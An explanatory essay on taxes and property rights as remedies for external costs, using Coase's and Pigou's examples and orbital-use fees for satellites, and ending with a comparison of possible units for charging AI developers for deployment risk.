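# Charging AI developers for the risk each deployment imposes on others: taxes, property rights and the satellite comparison

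## External costs, and the two classic remedies

An external cost is a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no part in the decision, and that isn't included in the activity's price. Smoke from a factory dirties the neighbours' washing, but neither the factory's owner nor its customers pay the laundry bill. Economists have two standard remedies. Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that the state could tax the activity. A tax or fee per unit equal to the extra harm each unit does to others is now called a Pigouvian charge. Coase replied in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that a tax is often the wrong tool, and that people can sometimes settle the matter themselves once the law has made clear who holds which rights. In a Coasean arrangement, the law defines rights over the shared resource and the parties trade or bargain over them.

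When a company deploys an AI system, either as a paid service or by publishing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), some of the cost may fall on other developers or the public. The two classic remedies for such external costs, taxes and property rights, were developed around problems involving farms, fisheries and smoke. Economists have since proposed an orbital-use fee, a yearly charge on each satellite for the collision risk it adds for other satellites, and a similar charge might suit AI developers. Whether a charge or a system of tradable rights could make developers bear the costs they impose depends on some fairly old economics, which is easiest to follow through examples involving trains and cattle.

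### Why the charge has to be marginal

Coase gave a numerical example of a railway whose steam engines throw sparks into the fields. One train a day provides services worth $150 a year and costs the company $50 to run. Two trains provide $250 of services and cost $100. The company runs the second train because it adds $100 of revenue for $50 of cost. But each train also burns $60 of crops a year. Including the crop damage, the second train costs $110 and provides only $100 of services. The first is still worth running, since it provides $150 of services for $110.

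The marginal external cost is the cost that one more unit imposes on other people, here $60 per train. If the government charges the company $60 for each train, the company keeps the first train and drops the second, and no official has to work out the right timetable. If the government instead charges $120 for each train, the total damage from two trains, even the first train loses money ($150 in revenue against $170 in costs), and a useful railway closes.

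Let B(n) be the operator's benefit from n units, C(n) the operator's own cost and D(n) the damage to others, and let a prime mark the change from one more unit. An operator who pays nothing for the damage expands until B′(n) = C′(n). The best quantity for society, n\*, satisfies B′(n\*) = C′(n\*) + D′(n\*). With a charge of t per unit, the operator expands until B′(n) = C′(n) + t, which gives n\* when t = D′(n\*). The right charge is therefore the damage from one more unit at the best quantity, which can be much lower than the damage from one more unit at today's overcrowded quantity.

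Average damage gives the wrong answer whenever harm rises faster than the number of units. Coase had a second example, in which cattle stray onto a neighbour's farm and eat a crop that sells for $1 a ton:

| Steers | Total crop loss | Loss added by the last steer | Average loss per steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 | $1.00 |
| 2 | $3 | $2 | $1.50 |
| 3 | $6 | $3 | $2.00 |
| 4 | $10 | $4 | $2.50 |

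Suppose that each steer belongs to a different person and earns its owner $2.40 a year after ordinary costs. The second steer is worth keeping because it destroys only $2 of crops, but the third destroys $3 and is not worth keeping. If each owner pays the average loss, the third owner pays $2 and still profits from bringing the steer. If each owner pays the marginal loss, the third would owe $3 and stays away. The two who remain pay $2 each, so the government collects $4 for $3 of damage. The revenue need not match the damage, because the charge is meant to get the decision about one more steer right.

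### Losses that need no correction

A firm can hurt its competitors badly without imposing any external cost on them. Pigou discussed the towns of his day that held back electric lighting to protect their own gasworks. Suppose a town buys 1,000 units of gas light at $10 each, and competition from electricity forces the price down to $8. The gasworks loses $2,000, but its customers save $2,000. When a field burns, by contrast, nobody gains what the farmer loses. The same reasoning applies if electricity replaces gas altogether, because in a competitive market it can do so only by selling at a price too low for the gasworks to cover even its running costs. Pigou concluded that businesses should not have to take account of such losses when they introduce better methods.

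So a developer that loses customers to a rival's better model has no claim here, and a charge to cover its losses would protect incumbents at their customers' expense.

Electricity bills are harder to classify. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, count the higher bills of households near data centres among AI's external costs. Part of the increase is only a price effect, in which new demand raises the price of power and sellers gain what households lose. But Faivre and Cen also describe utilities that build capacity for data centres, find that demand falls short, and spread the expense over all their customers. That part does look like an external cost, since a data centre's plans lead to the construction and others pay for it. Households may also deserve help with the price effect, but that help would be redistribution, and a corrective charge is a poor way to provide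 it.

### Open access

External costs build up quickly where many people draw on one resource. Feeny (1990) identified two traits of such resources: users are hard to keep out, and each user can leave less for the others. If nobody can exclude others or charge for the resource's use, economists call this open access.

On a hypothetical fishing ground, a lone boat lands $10 of fish a day, and each extra boat cuts every boat's catch by $1, so two boats land $9 each and three land $8 each. Running a boat costs $5 a day. Three boats together land $24 of fish at a cost of $15, and the $9 profit is the largest the ground can yield. A fourth boat would land $7 and make a $2 profit, so its skipper goes out. But the other three boats each lose $1, so the total catch rises by only $4, less than the $5 the extra boat costs to run. A fifth boat still makes a $1 profit. A sixth breaks even, and by then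 the fleet spends $30 a day to land $30 of fish.

The $9 has vanished although the sea is as rich as before. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced overfishing to this fact: under open access the fishery yields no rent, meaning no return beyond the cost of the effort. Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of ‘The Tragedy of the Commons’*, stresses that the cause is the lack of exclusive rights. Crowding is not required, since two boats racing for the best spot can waste part of the value. Nor does it help if one skipper nobly stays in port, because the others take the fish. (The waste is total only if all fishers are alike. Where some have lower costs than others, part of the value survives.)

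A charge of $3 a day, equal to the harm a fourth boat would do to the other three, keeps that boat at home. The state could levy this charge, but so could a private owner. Knight (1924), in *Some Fallacies in the Interpretation of Social Cost*, pointed out that a private owner who wants the largest possible income will charge the rent that stops use at the socially best point. In the fishing example, an owner who charges $3 gets three boats and earns $9. Charging $2 would bring four boats and charging $4 would bring two, and either would earn only $8. However, Salant and Seegert (2018), in *The Knight–Pigou Debate Revisited*, found that with several congested roads, two or more private owners would generally set tolls different from the ones Pigou recommended.

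### Pigou's case for a tax

Pigou distinguished an investment's private net product, which is what it yields to the investor, from its social net product, which is what it yields to everyone. The private product is larger when a landowner breeds rabbits for sport and does not pay for the damage they do to a neighbour's crops. It is smaller when someone hangs a lamp at the front door that also lights the street for free. Because people invest according to the private product, they invest too much in activities that harm others and too little in activities that benefit them.

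An external cost falls on someone who is not a party to any contract, so rewriting a contract's terms cannot fix it. Pigou thought that the state could correct the problem with taxes on harmful activities and bounties, or subsidies, for helpful ones. He cited Britain's petrol duty and its licence tax on motor cars as an incomplete version of the idea, since cars wear out the roads and the proceeds went towards their upkeep. Where the effects of many people's decisions interacted, as in the layout of a town, he thought prices were not enough and wanted an authority with the power to limit building directly.

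### Coase's reply

Pigou's account treats one party as the culprit and the other as the victim. Coase thought this was a mistake, because the harm is reciprocal. He gave the example of a confectioner whose noisy machinery had run for decades without troubling the doctor next door, until the doctor built a consulting room against the kitchen wall. Both of them caused the conflict, and stopping the machinery would hurt the confectioner just as the noise hurt the doctor. An economist would therefore ask which loss is larger.

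He then argued that if bargaining costs nothing and the rights are clear, the parties will avoid the larger loss no matter who holds the right. The cattle example can illustrate this if one rancher owns all the steers, each steer still earns $2.40, and the herd starts at three.

Suppose first that the rancher is liable for crop damage. The third steer earns $2.40 but adds $3 to the damages the rancher owes, so the rancher gets rid of it. The second adds only $2, so the rancher keeps it. With two steers, the rancher pays the farmer $3 a year.

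Now suppose that the rancher owes nothing for the damage. The third steer costs the farmer $3 in crops, so the farmer will pay up to $3 to have it removed. The rancher will accept anything above $2.40, so they agree on a price in between. The farmer would offer at most $2 to have the second steer removed, and the rancher would refuse. The herd is again two, because turning down a payment to remove a steer costs the rancher as much as paying the same amount to keep it.

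The rule does affect who ends up richer. Under the first rule, the farmer loses nothing. Under the second, the farmer bears $3 of crop loss and also pays for the removal of the third steer. The choice of rule therefore matters a great deal for fairness, even though the number of cattle is the same under both.

Economists call this result the Coase theorem, and they often take it as an argument against government intervention. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), Coase described it as a stepping stone towards studying a world with transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the affected parties, negotiating with them and enforcing the agreement. A farmer and a rancher can negotiate directly, but the thousands of people who breathe a factory's smoke can't. In such cases the law's first assignment of rights tends to persist, so a bad one does lasting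 damage. In the 1960 article Coase allowed that direct regulation may well improve matters when many people are involved, though he also thought that economists overrated it and that doing nothing is sometimes cheapest.

Coase's railway example shows why he distrusted the simple rule that whoever causes damage should pay for it. If the law makes the company compensate farmers for burnt crops, a farmer gets the market price whether or not the crop burns, and has no reason to leave the land beside the track empty. If the extra planting doubles the damage to $120 per train, even a single train loses money and the railway shuts down. Without liability, farmers would abandon the most exposed land and the company would run two trains. Coase calculated the net gain from that outcome as $250 of rail services, minus $100 to run the trains, minus $120 of burnt crops, minus $160 of crops no longer grown,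 plus $150 that the freed labour and materials produce elsewhere, which leaves society $20 better off than if the railway shut down. He chose the figures to make his point, and admitted that other figures would reverse the result.

Unlike compensation, a tax goes to the treasury, so the farmers still bear their own losses. But a tax can also lead to unnecessary spending. Suppose that smoke does $100 of damage a year, a filter costs $90, and the residents could avoid the smoke by moving, which would cost $40. A factory that faces a $100 tax installs the filter, and society spends $50 more than if the residents had moved. To prevent this, the government would have to know what every affected person could do to avoid the harm and how much it would cost. Coase could not imagine how anyone would collect such data.

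### Four instruments and the question about AI

Four instruments recur in proposals of this kind. A tax sets a price on each unit of the activity and lets firms choose how much of it to do. With tradable permits, the government fixes the total amount of the activity, and firms buy and sell rights to a share of it. Liability makes whoever caused the harm pay for it after it has happened. A cost-recovery user fee pays for a service such as inspection, so its rate depends on the inspectors' budget and may differ greatly from the cost of the harm. Faivre and Cen cite the fees on tobacco companies that help fund tobacco regulation in the United States.

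Each of these remedies requires information that someone has to obtain. Andrei and Garlappi (2025) note in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation* that a Pigouvian tax requires precise knowledge of the external cost, while Coasean bargaining requires well-defined rights and negligible transaction costs. Burnt crops have a market price, and a farmer knows whose cattle are in the field. For AI, the question is whether one more deployment imposes a cost on other people that anyone can identify and measure in a comparable way. If it does, the next question is whether a charge, a trade in rights, liability or a prior-approval rule would deal with it best.

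## The satellite charge and the six conditions it relies on

Low Earth orbit, the region up to 2,000 km above the ground, is an open-access resource much like the fishing ground. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming any part of space, and Rao and Rondina (2023), in *The Economics of Orbit Use*, read it as ruling out property rights over the slots that satellites occupy. An operator owns its satellite but cannot stop others from launching satellites nearby.

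Satellites share this region with debris, which includes spent rocket stages, dead satellites and fragments from old collisions. *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* (Turyshev, 2026) reports that the European Space Agency counted about 15,200 working satellites and 44,870 tracked objects in April 2026, and estimated that 1.2 million pieces between 1 and 10 cm across are also in orbit. Objects usually pass each other at more than 10 km a second, so even a piece that small can end a mission. In 2009 a dead Russian satellite, Cosmos 2251, hit a working one, Iridium 33. *Averting 'Gravity'* (Gopalan and Honnappa, 2026) reports that the collision produced more than 2,300 catalogued fragments, about 700 of which are still in orbit.

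A new satellite is one more object that other operators' satellites can hit, and if anything hits it, the fragments can endanger those satellites for years. The owner considers the risk to the new satellite before launching it, but has no financial reason to consider the risk to other operators' satellites.

### The charge in a small model

Rao and Rondina begin with a model small enough to solve by hand. All launches happen at the start. The satellites then work for two periods, and some of them collide before each period.

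Let X be the number of objects in orbit, working or not. A satellite survives to the next period with probability q(X), which falls as X rises and reaches zero when the orbit is full. If operators launch S satellites, collisions destroy (1 − q(S))S of them before the first working period. Each destroyed satellite leaves 1 + σ pieces behind, so σ (sigma) measures how much a collision adds to the number of objects. The orbit then contains

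g(S) = S + σ(1 − q(S))S

objects, and a satellite that has survived so far survives again with probability q(g(S)).

Launching a satellite costs F, each working period earns π, and r is the interest rate. The expected profit from one satellite is

V(S) = −F + πq(S)/(1 + r) + πq(S)q(g(S))/(1 + r)².

Under open access, firms keep launching until the profit is gone, as on the fishing ground, so launches stop at V(S) = 0.

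A planner who owned every satellite would instead choose S to make the whole fleet, S × V(S), as valuable as possible. One more satellite brings in V(S), but it also lowers the value of each satellite already in the fleet. The planner stops at the number S\* where the gain equals the loss:

V(S\*) = −S\* × π/(1 + r) × [q′(S\*)(1 + q(g(S\*))/(1 + r)) + q(S\*)q′(g(S\*))g′(S\*)/(1 + r)].

The right-hand side is the marginal external cost. It is positive because q′, the change in the survival probability from one more object, is negative. The first term in the square brackets is crowding, since an extra satellite makes an early collision more likely for all the others. The second term is debris, which makes a later collision more likely. (The 2023 working paper prints this condition without the S\* in front, but maximising the value of the fleet requires it.)

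Suppose that q(X) = 1 − X/5, π = 1, r = 0.05, F = 0.35 and σ = 1.25. Then g(S) = S + 0.25S². To find the open-access fleet, guess that no satellite survives to the second period. Profit is then zero when (1 − S/5)/1.05 = 0.35, which gives S = 3.16. The guess was right, because 3.16 satellites turn into 5.66 objects and the orbit is full at 5. For the planner, setting the slope of S × V(S) to zero gives S\* = 1.41. (The units are arbitrary, and one unit could stand for a thousand satellites.)

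| | Open access | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites launched | 3.16 | 1.41 |
| Chance of surviving to the first period | 37% | 72% |
| Chance that a survivor lasts to the second | 0% | 62% |
| Expected profit per satellite, before any charge | 0 | 0.74 |
| Value of the whole fleet | 0 | 1.04 |

A charge of 0.74 per satellite makes private operators stop at 1.41, because their profit after the charge is then zero. About 0.43 of the charge covers crowding and 0.31 covers debris. The total is more than twice the cost of a launch, so in this example most of a satellite's cost would fall on others without the charge. Operators make no profit with or without the charge, but with it the treasury collects 1.04 that would be lost under open access.

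In the cattle example, each extra steer did more harm than the last, but an extra satellite can do less harm once the orbit is overcrowded. At 3.16 satellites, one more causes only 0.60 of harm, because nobody has any second-period earnings left to lose. If a regulator measured the harm at that size and charged 0.60, the fleet would be about 1.67, which is still too large. The right charge is the harm an extra satellite does at the best fleet size, and nobody can observe that harm directly while the orbit is overcrowded.

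### From one launch to a yearly fee

In Rao and Rondina's full model, firms can launch every year, and a satellite earns π a year until a collision destroys it. Let L be a satellite's yearly chance of destruction. Under open access, launches continue until

π/F − r = L.

The left-hand side is the yearly return on a satellite minus what the same money would earn elsewhere. If a satellite costs $10 million and earns $1 million a year, and other investments pay 5%, operators will keep launching until every satellite has a 5% chance of being destroyed each year.

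The planner stops earlier, where

π/F − r = L + ξ.

Here ξ (xi) is the marginal external cost of a satellite as a fraction of its launch cost. If ξ is 3%, the planner accepts a yearly risk of only 2%. An orbital-use fee of $300,000 a year, which is 3% of the $10 million launch cost, would lead private operators to the same level of risk.

Rao and Rondina split ξ into three costs: crowding, the danger from new fragments, and the danger from debris that stays in orbit and breaks up into more debris. If all operators coordinated their paths perfectly, the crowding cost would disappear but the debris costs would remain. In their illustrative run, the planner's long-run fleet is about half the size of the open-access fleet, with about 80% less debris.

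Unlike liability, a fee also doesn't require anyone to identify whose satellite caused the damage. A 1972 convention makes whoever launched a satellite liable for the damage it does to other satellites, but a fragment a few centimetres wide is hard to trace to its owner. The fee requires only an estimate of the expected harm.

### Estimates for the real industry

Rao, Burgess and Kaffine (2020), in *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry*, estimated the fee in dollars. They combined the European Space Agency's debris counts and collision probabilities with the Union of Concerned Scientists' database of active satellites. These physical data cover 1957 to 2017 and altitudes from 100 to 2,000 km. Their economic data are the satellite industry's total revenues and costs from 2005 to 2015.

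They first estimated how the chance of collision depends on the number of satellites and the amount of debris. Then they estimated how debris grows with launches, collisions and anti-satellite missile tests. They also used the industry's revenues and costs to estimate how much collision risk operators would accept before they stopped launching. Using these estimates, they projected launches to 2040 twice, once with every firm pursuing its own profit and once with the whole fleet managed for maximum value. Each year's fee equals the part of the harm from one more satellite that a private firm would ignore.

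The fee starts at about $14,900 per satellite in 2020 and rises by roughly 14% a year, to about $235,000 in 2040. The average satellite earned about $2.1 million in profit in 2015, so the fee rises from 0.7% to 11% of that profit. The increase is partly because safer orbits are worth more, so each addition to the risk costs more.

With the fee, the long-run value of the industry in 2040 would be around $3 trillion instead of around $600 billion. These figures are for the whole fleet before the fee is deducted, so part of the gain would go to governments. Rao and colleagues tested how much the uncertainty in their fitted numbers mattered by recalculating the result with 250 alternative sets, and in 95% of them the value rose by a factor of between 4.18 and 6.49. Starting the fee in 2025 instead of 2020 would make the industry worth about $300 billion less in 2040, and starting it in 2035 would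 make it worth about $700 billion less.

I would not put much weight on the exact dollar amounts.

The range of 4.18 to 6.49 covers only uncertainty within the model, not the effects of its simplifications, some of which are large. The model leaves out collisions between pieces of debris, which probably makes the fee too low. It also assumes that half of all debris falls out of orbit each period, although debris 900 km up can last for centuries. But it charges every satellite the same amount, so the fee is probably too high for very small ones. Rao and colleagues describe their projections as order-of-magnitude approximations.

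The data also come from a time when orbit was much emptier. Operators launched 466 satellites in 2017, a record jump at the time. Gopalan and Honnappa give 2,695 launches for 2024 and 4,434 for 2025, and by October 2026 SpaceX's Starlink network alone had more than 11,000 satellites. A network that large endangers many of its own satellites, which changes the charge it should face. An operator that owned the entire fleet would be in the planner's position and need no charge. One that owns half of the fleet should pay only for the risk to the other half, because the full charge would count part of the harm twice. However, Rao and colleagues point out that a large operator might deliberately impose more risk on its competitors.

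### Why debris removal recovers so little

Rao and colleagues tested debris cleanup under open access, with the very generous assumption that half of all debris disappears every year at no cost. Cleanup recovers at most 9.5% of the value that open access destroys, and in the worst case it makes the loss about 3% larger.

In the open-access equation, the risk that operators accept depends on what a satellite earns, what it costs and the interest rate, and removing debris changes none of these. Suppose that firms launch until the yearly risk of losing a satellite is 0.1%. Removing debris lowers the risk for a while, so firms launch more satellites until it is back at 0.1%. The orbit then has less debris and more satellites, but is no safer.

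Removing debris may still be worth the cost. Turyshev cites NASA estimates that removing 50 large pieces would return between 0.1 and 10 times its cost over 30 years. Nudging large derelicts aside when a collision threatens might return up to 300 times its cost. But a project can repay its cost many times over and still leave most of the open-access loss in place. According to Gopalan and Honnappa, nobody has removed any debris from orbit as of 2026, so the question is still somewhat theoretical.

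### Runaway debris under a correct charge

The worst outcome for an orbit is Kessler syndrome, in which debris growth sustains itself because collisions create fragments that cause more collisions. Rao and Rondina found that even a charge equal to the full external cost doesn't always prevent this.

In their small model, the threshold for Kessler syndrome is the number of launches S_K at which g(S_K) equals the capacity of the orbit. A fleet above the threshold can work in the first period, but its debris makes the orbit useless in the second. In the example above, S_K is 2.90. Open access leads to 3.16 satellites, which is above the threshold, while the planner launches only 1.41, so here the charge keeps the orbit usable in the second period.

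Now suppose collisions produce far more debris (σ = 20) and launching is cheaper (F = 0.2). The threshold falls to 1.0. The best fleet below the threshold has about 0.72 satellites and is worth 0.69. A fleet of 1.98 satellites ruins the orbit after one period but is worth 0.74, so the planner chooses it. The correct charge is about 0.38 per satellite, and private operators who pay it will also launch 1.98 satellites and ruin the orbit.

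(Rao and Rondina illustrate the point with σ = 20 and a launch cost of 0.35. At that cost, the fleet that ruins the orbit is worth 0.48 and the best fleet below the threshold is worth 0.58, so the planner would actually hold back. Their conclusion is right, but it needs cheaper launches than their diagram assumes.)

The charge in this example measures the harm correctly, but the planner is maximising money, and one crowded period earns more than two careful ones. Rao and Rondina compare this to Clark's 1973 finding that a profit-maximising owner may hunt a species to extinction. Guaranteeing future generations a usable orbit, whatever today's satellites earn, requires a limit on launches as well as a charge.

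The full model covers many years, so the threshold becomes a region. Rao and Rondina define it as every combination of satellites and debris from which, under a given launch policy, debris grows without end. The region depends on the policy because an orbit that would recover under careful launching may not recover under open access. An orbit that enters the region remains usable at first but will eventually be lost unless the policy changes. The region is smaller for the planner than under open access, though it doesn't disappear. The planner is most likely to give up an orbit that already holds a lot of debris and few satellites, since its long-run returns are poor anyway. An orbit could easily reach that state before anyone introduced a charge.

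They estimate that under open access, the orbit at altitudes of 600 to 650 km would enter the region between 2040 and 2184, and the 2025 journal version gives the same range. The estimate is too sensitive to its assumptions for a regulator to know from it how much time is left. If earnings per satellite grow by more than 8% a year, the date falls between 2040 and 2045. If they grow by less than 3%, it falls after 2184. The estimate is even more sensitive to the number of fragments that form when two pieces of debris collide. With more than 450 fragments, the orbit had already entered the region by 2023, while with fewer than about 120 it would not do so until after the year 3000.

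Gopalan and Honnappa find a different kind of tipping point. In their model, satellites dodge debris, but each can handle only a limited number of close approaches at a time. As fragments multiply, satellites fail to avoid more of them, and the resulting collisions create more fragments. The amount of debris can then jump from a low stable level to a high one, though it never becomes infinite.

In one of their examples, debris jumps when the launch rate passes 2.51 per unit of time. Just before that point, 99% of satellites complete their missions. At a launch rate of 4, only 17% do, so operators launch more satellites but get about a quarter as much useful work from them. Returning debris to its low level then requires cutting launches to 26% below the tipping point. The debris count also stays low for a while after the launch rate passes the tipping point, so a fee that rose only when debris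 rose would rise too late.

Their model takes launches as given and doesn't include a fee. They recommend a rule that permits every launch while the number of fragments is below a threshold and none while it is above. A rule that instead cut launches when there were many working satellites would backfire, because collisions reduce the number of working satellites and the rule would then allow more launches.

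### Fees that vary with the risk

A single fee per satellite charges the same for a small craft that will soon burn up as for a bus-sized one that will drift for centuries. According to *International cooperation and competition in orbit-use management* (2022), the best charge in theory falls on every object in orbit, and earlier work shows how to divide it into separate fees for launch debris and for each stage of a satellite's life. In practice, a regulator needs a charge it can calculate from an application form.

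Turyshev proposes a fee proportional to

m × τ × φ × χ × (1 − p),

where m is the object's mass, τ is how long it will stay in a protected region after its mission, φ is the flow of possible collisions at its altitude, χ is how badly it would break up, and p is the probability that its owner disposes of it successfully. An operator who raised that probability from 90% to 99% would cut the fee by nine tenths. In an illustrative scale, a 300 kg satellite at 550 km with reliable disposal pays 1 unit, a 2,000 kg satellite at 850 km with less reliable disposal pays 8, and a discarded upper rocket stage at a similar altitude pays 20. These figures show only the ordering, and Turyshev does not convert them into dollars.

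In *OPUS*, Rao, Moretto and colleagues (2023) simulated a simpler fee that varies with altitude. Operators pay half of each satellite's expected yearly loss from collisions, which is $100,000 for a $10 million satellite with a 2% chance of being destroyed that year. They combined this fee with a rule that satellites must leave orbit within 25 years of the end of their mission, and compared the combination with a stricter 5-year rule without a fee.

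The fee led operators to cluster at low altitudes, where air drag soon clears away dead satellites. Derelicts ended up posing less danger than under the 5-year rule. The satellites' economic value was similar overall under the two policies, but with the fee it was higher at the start and end of the simulation and varied more in between. The fee did well because it let operators use high orbits while those were still clear, whereas the 5-year rule kept them out from the start. However, the simulation was a demonstration of the software, and Rao, Moretto and colleagues warn against treating the sizes of its effects as predictions.

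This fee is also only a rough stand-in for a Pigouvian charge, because it depends on the risk a satellite faces, not the risk it imposes. At the same altitude, a heavy satellite with no engine would pay the same rate as a light one that can steer out of the way. The two risks tend to rise together in a crowded orbit, but a fee based on the risk a satellite faces gives nobody a reason to build one that is safer for others.

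### Charges in force in 2026

Satellite operators in the United States pay fees, but none of these fees is an orbital-use fee. Turyshev finds no mature mechanism anywhere for pricing the long-lived risk that a satellite leaves after its mission.

The newest charge comes from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches. Under the FAA's *Space Launch and Reentry Licensing and Permitting User Fees* (2026), operators must pay a fee based on total payload weight for every licensed launch or re-entry from 2026 on. The 2026 rate is 25 cents a pound, up to a maximum of $30,000, according to the aviation magazine Flying. By 2033 the rate will rise to $1.50 a pound and the maximum to $200,000, according to Jalopnik's *FAA Will Begin Making Space Rockets Pay Tolls* (2026).

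A 300 kg satellite therefore adds about $165 to the bill in 2026. The operator pays this once, regardless of the satellite's altitude or how long it stays in orbit. Rao, Burgess and Kaffine's fee for 2020 was about $14,900 for every year in orbit. The FAA fee has a different purpose. It is mainly a user fee to recover costs, since 70% of the money is available for the FAA's own space office, according to PolicyRisk's copy of the statute.

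The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio, also charges yearly fees. In fiscal 2026 it set out to collect about $416 million from everyone it regulates, including satellite operators. To share its costs more fairly, it divides satellite networks into small and large constellations, with the line at 1,000 authorised satellites. The fees are a little more like an orbital-use fee because they are yearly and depend partly on the number of satellites. But the FCC charges for authorised satellites whether or not they are operating, so an operator can owe money for a satellite that has never been launched and endangers nobody. Operators also get no discount for the risk they remove by bringing a satellite down early.

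No government has tried an orbital-use fee, so the evidence for one comes entirely from models. In all of these models, open access leads to too many satellites and a well-chosen charge helps.

### The six conditions

The charge works in these models because satellites at least roughly meet six conditions. A charge on AI deployments would need its own version of each. Below, "the pool" means the resource or population of systems that a newcomer shares with those already there. For satellites, it is the orbit and everything in it.

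1. The regulator can count what it charges for, and the risk ends when the owner removes it. A satellite is easy to count. When it burns up in the atmosphere, it stops endangering others and its owner can stop paying, so a yearly fee also gives owners a reason to bring satellites down. (A launch fee does not, unless it comes with a refund.) The condition already fails for fragments, which nobody can recall. This is why Turyshev's formula charges in advance for the chance that disposal goes wrong.

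2. The harm falls mostly on others who pay the charge. Satellites endanger other satellites, so operators are both the cause of the problem and its victims. This limits the damage even without a charge, because a crowded orbit is a bad place to put a new satellite. It also makes the harm easier to value, since the losses appear in the accounts of the same industry that pays the fee. Some harm does escape, for example when satellites and debris interfere with astronomy. If most of it fell on outsiders, operators would have little reason to slow down on their own, and a calculation that maximised the value of the fleet would leave most of the damage out.

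3. Each newcomer adds a little to the total harm, without sudden jumps. A regulator can set a charge only if that addition is fairly stable. In the small model it climbs to about 1.1 as the fleet approaches the Kessler threshold and then drops by roughly half, because there is nothing left to ruin. Near such a point, a slightly low charge can cost the whole orbit, and a firm cap on launches is safer. Satellites must also be similar enough for one scale of risk to cover them all.

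4. Someone can estimate the rate, and the people who have to pay can accept the estimate. For satellites, space agencies publish debris counts and collision probabilities, and the physics is not in dispute. Even so, Rao, Moretto and colleagues say that reliable figures will need much better data on what operators earn and spend at each altitude. Simple measures can mislead as well. Starlink reported 144,404 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2024 and May 2025, up from 13,612 in the second half of 2022, but Turyshev explains that part of the rise came from a larger fleet and from SpaceX's decision to dodge at lower levels of risk. For runaway debris, space agencies rely on measures of risk and not on a single tipping-point number, according to *Space Sustainability* (2026).

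5. Money can make up for the losses. If a collision destroys a $10 million satellite, $10 million buys another one. A charge is suited to this kind of harm because it doesn't forbid anything: it lets an operator impose a risk on others as long as the operator's gain is greater than their expected loss. That is reasonable for equipment. It is much harder to defend for astronauts' lives, or for an orbit that will be useless for centuries, and the planner who ruins the orbit for a small profit shows what happens when the calculation treats such a loss like any other.

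6. The collector can reach nearly everyone who adds to the risk. Debris crosses borders freely, so a charge in one country does little if operators can launch from another. Rockets are conspicuous and every launching state has a duty under the Outer Space Treaty to supervise its own operators, which would let countries collect the fee separately if they agreed on the rate. Governments would also have to decide what to do about their own satellites. In December 2018, 430 of the 1,957 satellites in orbit had acknowledged military users, and a fee on commercial operators alone would miss much of the risk those satellites create.

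## What exactly would be charged: a release, or time in operation

A regulator can charge for a satellite once, at launch, or for every year it spends in orbit. Only the yearly fee rewards owners for bringing satellites down, which is partly why Rao and colleagues preferred it. The two charges are equivalent in their simplified model because it doesn't let owners remove satellites early. If an unexpected break-up fills an orbit with fragments, a yearly fee can rise until some owners remove their satellites. Rao and Rondina point out that, without a charge, an operator who was right to launch a satellite never gains by removing it before the end of its useful life.

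A launch fee also favours the owners of satellites already in orbit. It keeps newcomers out, which makes the orbit safer for existing satellites and encourages their owners to leave them there. A government could offer a rebate for bringing a satellite down, but the rebates might use up all the money the fee raised.

AI developers could likewise pay when they release a model or for as long as it operates. The satellite case suggests that the wrong choice can do more harm than no charge.

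### How a launch fee can backfire

*Economic Principles of Space Traffic Control* (Rao 2018) showed that announcing a launch fee can make an orbit more dangerous. The satellite in the earlier example costs $10 million and earns $1 million a year, while other investments pay 5%. A yearly fee of $300,000 cut the accepted risk from 5% to 2%. A permanent launch fee of $4.29 million would eventually have the same effect, because the satellite would then cost $14.29 million and earn 7% a year on that sum, which leaves 2% to cover losses.

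Now suppose that the government announces the launch fee a year ahead. An operator who launches in the last free year spends $10 million and needs $10.5 million back a year later to match other investments. The satellite earns $1 million. If it survives, it is also worth $14.29 million, because that is what a replacement now costs. With L as the chance of losing it, operators break even when

1 + (1 − L) × 14.29 = 10.5,

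which gives L = 0.34. Operators would keep launching until each satellite had a one-in-three chance of destruction. In reality they would run out of rockets first, but Rao found the same pattern in general. A launch fee announced in advance raises the risk of collisions and of Kessler syndrome just before it takes effect. A yearly fee causes no rush, because satellites that launch early have to pay it too.

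Rao also found that a permanent launch fee generally has to change by a growing amount each year. In this example, only a fee of $4.29 million can stay constant. A fee of $5 million would deter too many launches, so the government would have to promise a higher fee next year to persuade more operators to launch now, and then an even higher fee the year after. To hold the risk at 2%, the fee would have to reach about $10 million after 30 years, and few operators would believe a promise to keep raising it.

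The government could avoid the rush by imposing the fee without warning. Rao sets this option aside because firms would start guessing what the regulator might do next. The yearly fee, however, requires a legal right to exclude satellites from an orbit, which is probably harder to establish than control over launches.

A fee on AI releases that started in January would give developers a reason to release models in December to avoid it. If they published the weights, nobody could recall them afterwards.

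### Five things a regulator could count

A good unit for the charge would cause the risk to others, and the risk would stop when the unit did. A satellite passes both tests fairly well. The table applies them to five candidates for AI. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes.)

| Unit | Does it cause the risk? | Does the risk stop when it does? |
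|---|---|---|
| Training run | Indirectly, by creating a model that someone may later use | No, the model remains |
| Model release | It starts the risk, but use determines how much harm follows | No, a release is over in a day and use continues |
| Customer deployment (one firm's use of a model in its product) | Yes, by an amount that depends on the product | Mostly, when the firm removes it |
| Running agent | Yes, through its actions | Mostly, though its code and messages may remain |
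| Token | Weakly, since a token in a poem counts the same as one in a cyberattack | Yes |

*Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed current rules that apply above a threshold of computing power. All of them set that threshold by the computing used for training, and none attaches a duty to the computing used to run the finished model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

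In 2023, Brian Slesinsky proposed a small tax on API calls, the requests that programs send to a hosted model, to discourage people from running models unsupervised in a loop. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* that users would pack more work into each call, and that developers would build the most powerful model they could so that each call was worth the tax. He preferred to tax training, with a tax that rose faster than the size of the training run, because he thought that training posed the greatest danger and that large runs were easier to detect.

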